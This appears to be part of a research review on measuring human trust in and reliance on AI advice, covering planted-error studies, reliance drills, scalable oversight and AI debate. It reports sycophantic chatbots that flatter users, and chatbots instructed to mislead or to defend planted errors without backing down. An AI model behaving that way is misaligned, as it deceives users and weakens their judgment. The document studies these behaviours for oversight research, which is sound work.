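A single trust rating may have to summarize reliance that changed over time. In an experiment by Love and colleagues, 89 people completed about 100 rounds in which they estimated the proportions of two colors in a display, usually saw a machine's recommendation, estimated again and learned the answer. The recommendations were accurate at first, poor for 20 rounds, and then accurate again. The average weight of advice was .57 in the first phase, .32 in the second and .46 in the third. If the researchers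 had asked for one trust rating at the end, a person who dwelt on the bad rounds might have given a lower rating than someone who had behaved identically but thought mainly about the last few rounds.

Love and colleagues studied how people combine their own estimates with advice. They compared a model in which people always move the same fraction of the way toward the advice with models in which that fraction grows or shrinks as the advice gets further from their estimate. The fixed-fraction model fitted best for 63 people in the first phase and 50 in the last, but for only 36 in both. The experiment did not collect trust ratings, so the results describe only how people use advice.

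The weight of advice can be a noisy measure. In 26% of rounds, it was below 0 or above 1, probably because people couldn't place the mouse precisely. Love and colleagues therefore suggest estimating each person's weight from many rounds together, by fitting a line to how far the person moved at each distance from the advice.

Acting first can also change the rating, since people may partly be describing what they just did. Patton also cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to. Either process would make ratings and behavior agree more closely. But asking about trust first might influence the choice, so Patton asked afterward.

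Ratings may also reflect demand effects, which occur when participants respond the way they think the researcher wants. Someone who assumes the researchers built the AI might rate it generously. If everyone added one point out of politeness, the average would be too high but the correlation with reliance would stay the same. If some people were more polite than others, the correlation would fall, unless the polite ones also followed the AI's advice to please the researchers. Demand effects could therefore make the link between trust and reliance look weaker or stronger than it is.

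A general inability to report attitudes can't explain why self-reported trust predicts behavior less well than self-reported attitudes do on average. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes the more radical view that people can't report their own mental processes accurately, so questionnaires can never predict behavior well. But it also cites an average correlation of .38 between self-reported attitudes and behavior, which is higher than the correlation for trust.

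Researchers could test these possibilities by randomly assigning people to rate their trust before using a system, immediately afterward, or the next day. They could also tell some participants that the AI's developers will read the ratings, and others that only an independent group will. If the timing or the audience changed the correlation between ratings and behavior, the way people form ratings would be part of the reason the measures diverge.

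### Two different things

If trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, a weak correlation between them might be expected. In Lee and See's account, trust affects intentions and intentions affect behavior. In the meta-analyses that Schulze and Wittmann list, attitudes correlated with intentions at .42 to .60, and intentions with behavior at .41 to .62. If both correlations were .5 for an AI system, and trust affected reliance only through intentions, trust and reliance would correlate at .5 × .5, or .25, which matches the best current estimate for AI advice. The match may be a coincidence, since attitudes generally predict behavior better than this calculation implies.

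Dang and colleagues warn against the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. Questionnaires typically ask people to reflect on their everyday behavior, while tasks record responses to an unusual situation. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* likewise concludes that ratings and tasks capture different aspects of self-control, and that poor reliability is not the only reason they disagree. Research on AI has a similar problem with names. Love and colleagues call the weight of advice a measure of trust, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls scores on a trust questionnaire "subjective reliance."

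Trust ratings may differ from logged reliance because trust and reliance are different things, or because what people say differs from what they do. Researchers could find out which by also asking people about their reliance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review that recommends keeping trust and reliance separate, describes a suitable questionnaire by Hou and colleagues. It asks how people use generative AI to solve problems, and distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. If people's answers matched their logs but not their trust ratings, this would indicate that trust and reliance are different things. Answers that matched the trust ratings but not the logs would indicate that the difference is mainly between what people say and what they do.

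The claim that trust and reliance are different is compatible with almost any correlation between their measures, so it helps explain the divergence only when researchers also identify what else affects reliance.

### How the explanations combine

The best-supported explanation is that people rely on machines for reasons other than trust. It explains both the weak correlation between trust and reliance across people and the experiments in which reliance changed but trust ratings did not. Noise probably makes the correlation look somewhat weaker than it is, and matching the questions closely to the behavior strengthens it a little. Researchers have tested the effects of memory and politeness least, and some of these effects may even have strengthened the published correlations.

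Several moderate causes could together produce a correlation as weak as the observed one. Suppose trust minus self-confidence correlates at .5 with people's stable level of reliance, and workload, the effort of checking the AI's output and the available alternatives account for the remaining variation in reliance. If trust and self-confidence vary equally and are uncorrelated, trust alone would correlate with reliance at about .35 (.5 × .71). If the trust and reliance measures have reliabilities of .9 and .5 respectively, measurement error would lower the observed correlation to about .24.

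The assumed .5 is realistic, since Patton found a correlation of .32 between use and trust minus self-confidence, which rises to about .48 after the same correction for noise. But trust alone had a correlation of only .12 with use in that experiment, half what this calculation predicts. Self-confidence apparently mattered more than trust there, whereas the formula gives them equal weight.

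## Measuring reliance in open-ended conversations with language models

Most behavioral measures of reliance fit tasks in which a person answers one question, receives one piece of advice and then gives a final answer that researchers can check. Conversations with language models, the systems behind chatbots, often have none of these features.

Suppose a nurse inherits $40,000 and is inclined to put it all toward her mortgage. She talks it over with a chatbot for ten turns. The chatbot asks what she would live on if she lost her job, then recommends putting only $10,000 toward the mortgage. When she replies that she hates being in debt, it raises the figure to $25,000. She puts $20,000 toward the mortgage and the rest in a savings account.

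The nurse started by asking about her mortgage and ended up deciding how much cash to keep on hand, because the chatbot had brought up her job. Stanford GSB describes research in which AI financial advice mentioned liquidity (how easily people can get at their money) in 83% of responses, although only 6% of users had raised it. A chatbot may influence a decision mainly by bringing up a new subject, but researchers can't tell where the idea came from by comparing the nurse's first and final answers.

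She also received more than one piece of advice. Her weight of advice is (20 − 40) / (10 − 40), or 0.67, when measured against the first recommendation, and (20 − 40) / (25 − 40), or 1.33, when measured against the second. The same decision therefore counts either as moving two-thirds of the way to the advice or as overshooting it. The second recommendation was also partly based on her own opinion.

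An AI's accuracy can also change during a conversation. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 language models on three sets of clinical questions. When the possible answers were presented over several turns instead of all at once, the models became less accurate and less likely to resist wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average. A model's score on single questions is therefore a poor guide to how much a user should rely on it later in a conversation.

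The nurse's $40,000 was more an inclination than a first answer. Many users don't have even an inclination, because they open a chatbot to find out what their options are.

Finally, nobody knows the right answer for the nurse, because it depends on interest rates, whether she keeps her job and how much she minds debt. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving, spending and investing that standard economic models recommend. Economists can use such models to assess advice to thousands of people, but not to determine how much one nurse should pay to stop worrying about her mortgage.

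### Measures for long conversations

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces these failures to three features of language models. People use them interactively, so their influence builds up over many exchanges. They produce long texts, and a user can accept only part of a text. People also use them for a wide range of tasks, from programming to relationship advice, so no single standard of success applies. The paper proposes measures and a source of data for each difficulty.

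| Difficulty | What researchers could measure | Where the data would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance develops over many turns, without one clear decision | How much people adopt over a session, and how far each reply influences them | Logs and transcripts |
| People accept some parts of a reply and reject others | How much they rewrite, how similar the texts are in meaning, and which parts they keep | Texts from before and after |
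| Success means something different in each kind of task | Whether people accomplished the task by the standards of its field | Finished work and later follow-up |
| The task has no correct answer | Whether people reached their own goals, how they feel and what they do later | Surveys and long-term tracking |
| Wrong answers sound as convincing as right ones | Whether people rely more on right answers, and whether they check | Experiments with planted errors |

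Measures of rewriting are easy to automate, but they treat all words as equally important. Normalized edit distance, for example, counts the characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, and divides by the length. Suppose an AI drafts the insurance clerk a 1,200-character letter that offers a customer $500 instead of $5000. If she only adds the missing zero, the edit distance is less than 0.001, and she appears to have accepted the whole draft. She appears to have relied on the AI very little if she rewrites every sentence but keeps the wrong amount.

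The more radical proposal is to judge reliance by its results. Ibrahim and colleagues would call it overreliance when someone relies on a language model and doesn't achieve the desired outcome, and underreliance when someone doesn't rely on the model and misses an outcome they could only have achieved by relying on it.

These definitions work without an answer key, but they are open to Fok and Weld's objection that a sound decision can turn out badly. If the nurse follows good advice and then has an expensive accident, she counts as having overrelied. Luck averages out over a hundred yes-no questions, but not over decisions people face only once or twice, such as what to do with an inheritance. Also, only the definition of underreliance compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, so the definition of overreliance includes people who would have failed whatever they did.

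Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of harm from overreliance on language models is still limited, and attribute this partly to a lack of valid measures. This lack is a good reason to develop better measures, but it doesn't show that the harm is large.

### Inferring overreliance from clicks and keystrokes

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people worked. Seventy-seven people from two universities used a chatbot based on GPT-4 for three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

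The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make specific mistakes and defend them, which gave them a way to score overreliance:

- In a quiz, people ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a wrong but plausible ranking. Overreliance was how much worse people did with it than without it.
- In a second task, people summarized a 700-word article about sneezing. Overreliance was the share of 11 planted errors that remained in the summary.
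- In a third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen. Overreliance was the share of 20 planted errors, such as wrong admission prices, that remained in the plan.

The researchers then cut the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and had a program group similar ones. Of the 154 groups, 54 passed consistency checks, and 18 of these came from people with unusually high or low overreliance. The researchers found five patterns in them.

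| Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six often lengthy passages a minute without editing them | Pasted one to three, and edited some of them |
| Quiz | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its reply, then ranked the items on their own |
| Summary | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted a long block | Placed the cursor precisely and made small changes |
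| Summary and trip | No matching pattern | Read the task before turning to the chatbot |
| Quiz | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

The scoring partly produces the first pattern, because anyone who pastes a whole itinerary also pastes its errors. Reading the task first is more informative because people do it before they have any advice to accept.

The last pattern is the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that these nine participants sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. However, participants were supposed to answer the quiz from common sense, without outside sources, so their main way to check an answer was to question the chatbot, which was instructed never to back down. One participant wrote that after a discussion "it convinced me." With a chatbot that admits its mistakes, the same behavior might be a sign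 of careful use.

The statistical results also warrant caution. A new segment began every second, so neighboring segments were nearly identical, and each segment was given the participant's score for the whole task. A few participants could therefore account for most of the segments in a group. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

After each task, participants also filled in the 12 items of Jian's trust scale. The paper doesn't report the scores. It uses only participants' written accounts of how they reached their answers, which helped the researchers interpret the patterns. The scores could have shown whether people who trusted the chatbot more kept more of its errors. But even a strong correlation would have been ambiguous, because people who noticed the errors had good reason to lower their ratings and could have agreed literally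 with the item "The system is deceptive."

Researchers still need a scoring rule when they have logs. The researchers could label a pattern as overreliance only because they had planted the errors. To apply the patterns to the nurse's conversation, they would have to assume that frequent pasting means the same thing when nobody knows which advice is wrong.

### Reliance drills

Employers can also plant errors. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose an exercise modeled on the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes an AI system give bad advice by editing its output or giving it hidden instructions to mislead. People pass if they recognize and reject the mistake. In one example, hidden instructions lead a language model to attribute a patient's heart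 sound to the wrong condition, with a short and convincing explanation.

The investigator first chooses a mistake that matters but isn't obvious, and assesses the danger. After the drill, the investigator corrects any harm, warns the people who missed the mistake, and sends those who repeatedly miss mistakes on a course. Hunter and colleagues would never run a live drill in nuclear command, and they suggest letting some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious, too suspicious of good advice, or inclined to use AI systems that nobody monitors.

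Drills would show what people do in their real jobs, which few other measures can. But someone who rejects everything the AI produces passes every drill, so employers would also have to count how often people reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that one would solve better alone. By that definition, missing a mistake doesn't prove overreliance, because a doctor who misses an AI's wrong diagnosis might have made the same one unaided. To find out, the employer would need comparable doctors to diagnose the same case without AI.

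Individual results would also be imprecise. If the clerk catches seven of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. More drills would narrow the range but also make her more watchful than usual.

Planting errors is harder when a task has no fixed answers. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They then measured overreliance with a different task, in which participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and could copy from 20 AI suggestions. The researchers considered half of these suggestions impossible. People whose chatbot had used personal information about them accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the others.

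Even this answer key is doubtful. The supposedly impossible uses include replacing a compass needle, which a magnetized steel paperclip can do, and picking a deadbolt lock. Someone who accepted these uses may have known they were possible. And a person who carelessly copies uses for a paperclip may still think hard before following advice about a marriage.

### Asking people later what they did

People usually act on personal advice after the conversation ends, so chat logs don't record whether they followed it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked participants whether they had followed the advice they received. The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of the UK population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health,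 career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

The control group's figure shows that "following advice" can mean something as minor as trying a recipe or taking a walk that someone had already planned. The trial had no group that thought about a problem for 20 minutes without AI, so it can't show how many people would have done the same thing anyway. Luettgau and colleagues also note that people may misremember, or say they followed advice because it seems the right thing to say.

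How often participants followed the advice didn't depend on how much was at stake. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it, and the rate was also above 60% for high-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, and see this as a safety concern. But higher stakes are a reason for more caution only if the advice might be bad. In this trial, a filter removed harmful replies before participants saw them, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of participants would have seen one without it. The trial therefore shows that people readily act on advice that is mostly harmless, but it couldn't test whether they would reject dangerous advice.

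The trial also shows that reliance is hard to judge by outcomes. At follow-up, people who had discussed a problem felt no better than people who had discussed hobbies. Those who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on any suggestion lifts people's mood, or people who are ready to change both take advice and feel better. By the definition in Ibrahim and colleagues, anyone who wanted to feel better, followed the advice and didn't improve has overrelied, even if the advice was sound, such as seeing a doctor about a lump.

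People's answers may depend on when researchers ask. In the British trial, which asked what people had done, they were slightly more likely to say they had followed advice when the chatbot knew personal details about them (77.7% versus 73.6%). In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, which asked minutes after the conversation, people with a personalized chatbot reported being less receptive to its advice after the first session, although the gap narrowed over the five days.

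### Taking the AI away

In a withdrawal test, researchers let people use an AI for some time, then remove it and test how well people do alone. Researchers score this test instead of the conversation, so they can choose questions with known answers even if people had used the AI for open-ended work.

If the clerk did worse on her first day without the AI, that would not by itself show that she had lost skill, since the forms might have been harder that day. A better design would randomly assign clerks to work with or without the AI for several months, then have all of them check the same forms unaided. Testing them again two weeks later would help separate a lasting loss of skill from the disruption of returning to an old routine. Some participants in the survival quiz similarly used the chatbot first and then worked alone, but fifteen minutes is far too short for anyone to lose a skill.

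Withdrawal tests measure dependence, which is different from overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, and overdependence as a lasting habit of substituting the AI for one's own judgment. A claims clerk might accept many wrong answers from the AI and still work well alone, or catch every error and slowly forget how to read a claim form.

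Doing worse without a tool isn't always a problem. People who use calculators may get slower at mental arithmetic, but calculators are reliable and the lost skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models are more worrying because they make mistakes and could weaken the broad abilities, such as critical thinking, that people need to notice those mistakes. A withdrawal test for this concern should therefore have people find errors in AI output as well as do the original task.

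### Questionnaires about reliance and dependency

Other researchers ask people directly about their reliance. People fill in the questionnaire by Hou and colleagues after solving a problem with AI. According to *Beyond AI Literacy*, its internal consistency is .84. Its division into four kinds of use held up in two further sets of responses (730 and 1,173). The Generative AI Dependency Scale by Goh and colleagues covers preoccupation with AI, negative consequences of using it, and withdrawal. In six studies with 1,333 people, its internal consistency was at least .92 and its test-retest reliability was .87. People with higher scores tended to do worse on tasks and in critical thinking.

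"Withdrawal" in this scale means what people report about being without AI, so it can't replace a test in which they work without it. A clerk may feel lost without the system and still do her job as well as ever. For emotional dependence, however, the feeling is what needs to be measured. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines two studies, one of them a randomized trial. Its four outcomes include emotional dependence and problematic use, neither of which can be scored against an answer key.

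Self-report is much weaker as a measure of skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* pools three comparisons between how much people think they know about AI and how they score on a test, and reports an average correlation of .055 (95% confidence interval about −.05 to .16). All three comparisons come from one research program. Questions about habits may do better. The same review describes work by Lau and colleagues in which people who reported thinking more critically about AI output checked claims more often and in more ways, and judged them more accurately in a fact-checking task. But people can exaggerate their habits too. Users of the medical search engine reported reading far more sources than they had opened.

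The five-day study lets us compare self-reports with behavior directly, though it concerns sharing personal information rather than reliance. Akbulut and colleagues found that people described their conversations as equally deep and intimate whether or not the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In the transcripts, however, the number of personal disclosures grew faster when the chatbot remembered. This result was exploratory, and the difference in average counts (3.34 versus 3.04) could be due to chance. Both measures could also be accurate, since someone can mention many small personal facts without saying anything intimate.

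In yes-no tasks, behavioral measures have a clear advantage over questionnaires because researchers can count the wrong answers that people accept. In open-ended conversations, behavioral measures keep that advantage mainly when researchers plant errors, and planted errors can't be used to measure how a chatbot influences which questions people ask. Self-report is more useful in these conversations than in yes-no tasks because only the user knows what they wanted, and often only they know what they did afterward. However, self-report still can't show whether the user noticed a specific error, such as a false interest rate.

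Researchers could make self-reports more credible by checking some of them. In a study of financial advice, for example, they could ask participants before the conversation what they hope to achieve, keep the transcript, and ask a month later what they did with their money. They could also ask a random tenth of participants for a bank statement. If 75% of that group say they followed the advice but the statements confirm it for only 50%, the researchers would know roughly how far to discount everyone else's answers.

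## Choosing measures for studies of overreliance and human oversight of AI

Companies train language models partly by having people rate answers or pick the better of two, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the ones those raters favored. If raters accept convincing mistakes, this training teaches the model to make them.

People also review AI output before anyone acts on it. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, points out that calls for more human oversight make users the last line of defense against AI failures. Reviewers sometimes miss these failures. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented.

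An AI system's output is harder to check when the system has more knowledge than the person checking it. Researchers in scalable oversight, which some call amplified oversight, study how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Many proposals give the supervisor help from another AI. Researchers then have to find out whether this help improves the supervisor's decisions or only makes the supervisor more likely to accept the AI's output.

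### What an oversight study has to estimate

An oversight study has to estimate how often judges accept correct outputs and how often they reject incorrect ones. Researchers should also compare the judges' accuracy with the accuracy they would have achieved by always accepting the AI's answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows why that comparison matters. In the study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, first alone and then again after questioning a chatbot. When the researchers had asked the chatbot the same questions beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the chatbot's original answers would have given 75%. The results imply that people's final answers matched the chatbot's original answers about 82%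 of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong.

In 72 cases, people answered correctly although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. The chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation in 20 of these cases, so the 72 can't all be counted as errors that people detected.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions after reading GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also got an AI-written list of points to check. In both groups, the research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

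An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy is sensible but stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

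Researchers who want to study how people will supervise AI more capable than themselves should choose questions that experts can answer but the judges can't answer alone. The judges stand in for the future supervisors, and researchers check the judges' answers against the experts'. This is called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of the judges and that of the experts.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

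In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in reply to real users. Specially trained raters supplied the answer key. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

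The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. When the researchers used people's majority verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the hard sentences. They gave nine groups of about 72 people each a different kind of help, and compared them with a group that had none. Most versions showed some combination of search results, evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The researchers defined overreliance as doing worse than the unaided group on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. This accounts for mistakes people would have made anyway, and participants don't have to answer before seeing the AI's help.

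| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

People overrelied on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its reasoning or a confidence score. Seeing only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Signal detection discrimination (*d*′) was about 0.9 without help, 1.2 with the evidence, and 1.0 when the reasoning and verdict were added. The reasoning and verdict mostly made people more inclined to agree with the AI.

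The finding of overreliance is stronger than the finding that evidence helps. The overall benefit of evidence had a *p*-value of .023, and it was the only significant benefit among nine kinds of help. If none of the nine worked, a result that strong would still turn up in as many as one study in five. The benefit also disappeared in a later round, a change that a single session would have missed. By then the workers had more practice and judged 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly without help, and seeing everything the fact-checker produced, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

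### Debate with human judges

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views about COVID-19. They decided whether a claim was true, stated their confidence, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, and answered again. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with the adviser.

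The adviser won over judges who were wrong in 74.7% of cases when it argued for the right answer, and got judges who were right to give up their answer in 50.7% of cases when it argued for the wrong one. Judges could therefore tell good arguments from bad, but only to some extent.

Rahman and colleagues also measured confidence calibration, meaning how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone with no information who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to the single adviser, which is worse than always saying 50%.

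*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about little-known science. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly by chance, which would exaggerate its gain. The difference between the two groups' final accuracies could also be due to chance.

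Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the judges who read debates, including some who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% of judgments were right. Of the judgments made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 75% were right, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. An organization could accept the confident judgments and send the others for further review.

Both debate experiments measured accuracy and confidence rather than trust in the AI. Confidence can differ from trust, because a judge may be sure which answer is right while trusting neither debater.

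Both also compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time by design, which is a weak baseline. In the DeepMind study, people who saw two fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts did not overrely, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people with no help. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments because there was so much to read.

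Half the participants in Recchia's first experiment also read arguments for both answers before questioning the chatbot. They did better than the others when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, but not significantly better overall, and their confidence was less well calibrated. The chatbot was usually right, so people who confidently deferred to it got good calibration scores. Measuring only calibration would have made the group that was worse at resisting errors look better.

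### Why a trust rating is a poor training goal

When a company trains a model to get higher ratings, the model learns to do whatever raises them. Accuracy can raise trust ratings if people see how the answers turn out, but flattery can raise them too.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and consequences in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

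Nobody knew who was at fault in those conflicts, so the greater conviction was not necessarily a mistake. The other two experiments partly solve this problem by using dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the results were similar. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dilemma, and they apologized or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a disapproving reply and 50% after a flattering one.

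Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so their results may reflect dislike of a critical chatbot rather than a preference for a flattering one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an ordinary version of the language model GPT-5.4-mini, two flattering versions, and one instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. About 400 people either discussed policy with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written.

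| Version | Accuracy when a simulated user pushed for wrong answers | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than all other versions, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering versions |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

The trust ratings did not reflect a large difference in accuracy between the versions. A company that chose by these ratings would pass over the most accurate version and would have no clear reason to prefer the ordinary version to one that nearly always gave in. But the accuracy figures come from a separate test, and participants had little chance to notice the difference while discussing policy or emails. The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the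 quality of the finished emails, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery harmed these users.

Asking people to choose between systems instead of rating them doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

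Acceptance would be an equally poor training goal, because it rewards persuasion. A better goal is the accuracy of people's final decisions on cases with known answers. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) proposes that AI systems estimate people's overtrust and counter it, which they couldn't do from trust ratings alone.

### What questionnaires add

Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people will use an oversight tool. The low ratings for the accuracy-first chatbot suggest that people might avoid it if they had a choice, so its designers could try to make it more pleasant without making it less accurate.

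Questionnaires can also reveal distrust that people don't act on. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. People trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced their judgments just as much. Had the researchers measured only behavior, they would have concluded that the label had no effect. Because the added distrust didn't protect people, a stronger warning may not be the right remedy.

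Reviewers can also distrust an AI's output without showing it because they have no time to act on their distrust, like the insurance clerk with two minutes to document an error. They need more time rather than practice at spotting errors.

Finally, ratings can help explain why behavior changed. Evidence stopped helping the more experienced fact-checkers, perhaps because they had become good enough to find it themselves, or because they had stopped reading it after some bad experiences. Trust ratings from each session would help distinguish these explanations, since trust should have fallen in the second case. Jain and colleagues also asked people how helpful the AI's output was. Comparing those ratings with accuracy would show whether people rated the misleading kinds of help highest.

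### Matching measures to questions

| Question | Main measure | Useful additions |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption: will people use the tool? | Whether they keep using it when they are free to stop | Trust scale, intended use |
| Overreliance: do they accept errors? | Wrong AI answers they accept, compared with the same mistakes by people without AI | Right AI answers they reject |
| Calibrated deference: do they defer in the right cases? | Discrimination and readiness to accept | Accuracy from always accepting |
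| Change over time | The same behavioral measure in several sessions, with new cases | Trust ratings, a test without AI |
| Mechanism: why do they accept or reject? | Experiments that vary one cause, such as time pressure | Trust, self-confidence, time spent, gaze |

These measures suit tasks with an answer key. For open-ended conversations, researchers may have to plant errors or ask people later what they did.

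### A workable protocol

Suppose researchers want to know whether office workers can catch a language model's mistakes about contracts. Each question has a yes-or-no answer that lawyers have checked, and the model is right 90% of the time. The researchers randomly divide 300 people into three groups of 100:

- People in the unaided group answer without AI.
- People in the immediate group see the model's answer and explanation along with the question.
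- People in the answer-first group answer alone, see the model's answer, and then give a final answer.

The unaided group shows how many of the model's mistakes people would have made anyway. Recchia's second experiment had only ten people in such a group, too few for a firm comparison. The answer-first group shows who changed their minds. Comparing it with the immediate group shows whether answering first altered people's reliance, as it did in some earlier experiments.

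Studies should pay participants for accuracy so that they have a reason to check the AI's answers, though this may not eliminate overreliance. Jain and colleagues offered some people double pay for being right at least 80% of the time, and those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still overrelied.

Paying the same amount for every right answer also rewards deference. If the model is right on 18 of 20 questions, someone who accepts all its answers gets 18 right. Suppose the researchers instead pay 10 cents for a right answer on each of those 18 questions and 90 cents on each of the other two. Accepting everything and rejecting everything then both earn $1.80, and only people who can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones can reliably earn more. This scheme would probably make people more suspicious than they are at work, so it suits a test of whether they can find errors. Equal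 pay is better for measuring how much they normally rely on the model.

The number of errors needs the most planning:

20 questions × 10% wrong = 2 errors per person

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a person who sees 20 of its answers will see two errors on average. With two errors, a person's rate of accepting wrong answers can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the researchers draw questions at random, about 12% of people will see no errors (0.9²⁰) and another 27% will see only one. Showing each person ten errors at that accuracy would take 100 questions.

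Group averages are more precise. The smallest difference between two groups that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / (*n* × *m*))

where *p* is the rate of accepting errors, *n* the number of people per group, *m* the number of errors each person meets, and *r* the correlation between one person's responses to different errors. The table assumes a *p* of .5 and an *r* of .2.

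| People per group | Errors per person | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 15 percentage points |
| 200 | 2 | 11 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 percentage points |

Doubling the number of people helps about as much here as giving each person five times as many errors. But researchers can identify which individuals overrely only by giving each person more errors. The formula also assumes that all errors are equally hard to spot. If everyone sees the same two errors, the result may depend on how obvious those two are, so researchers should draw errors from a large pool.

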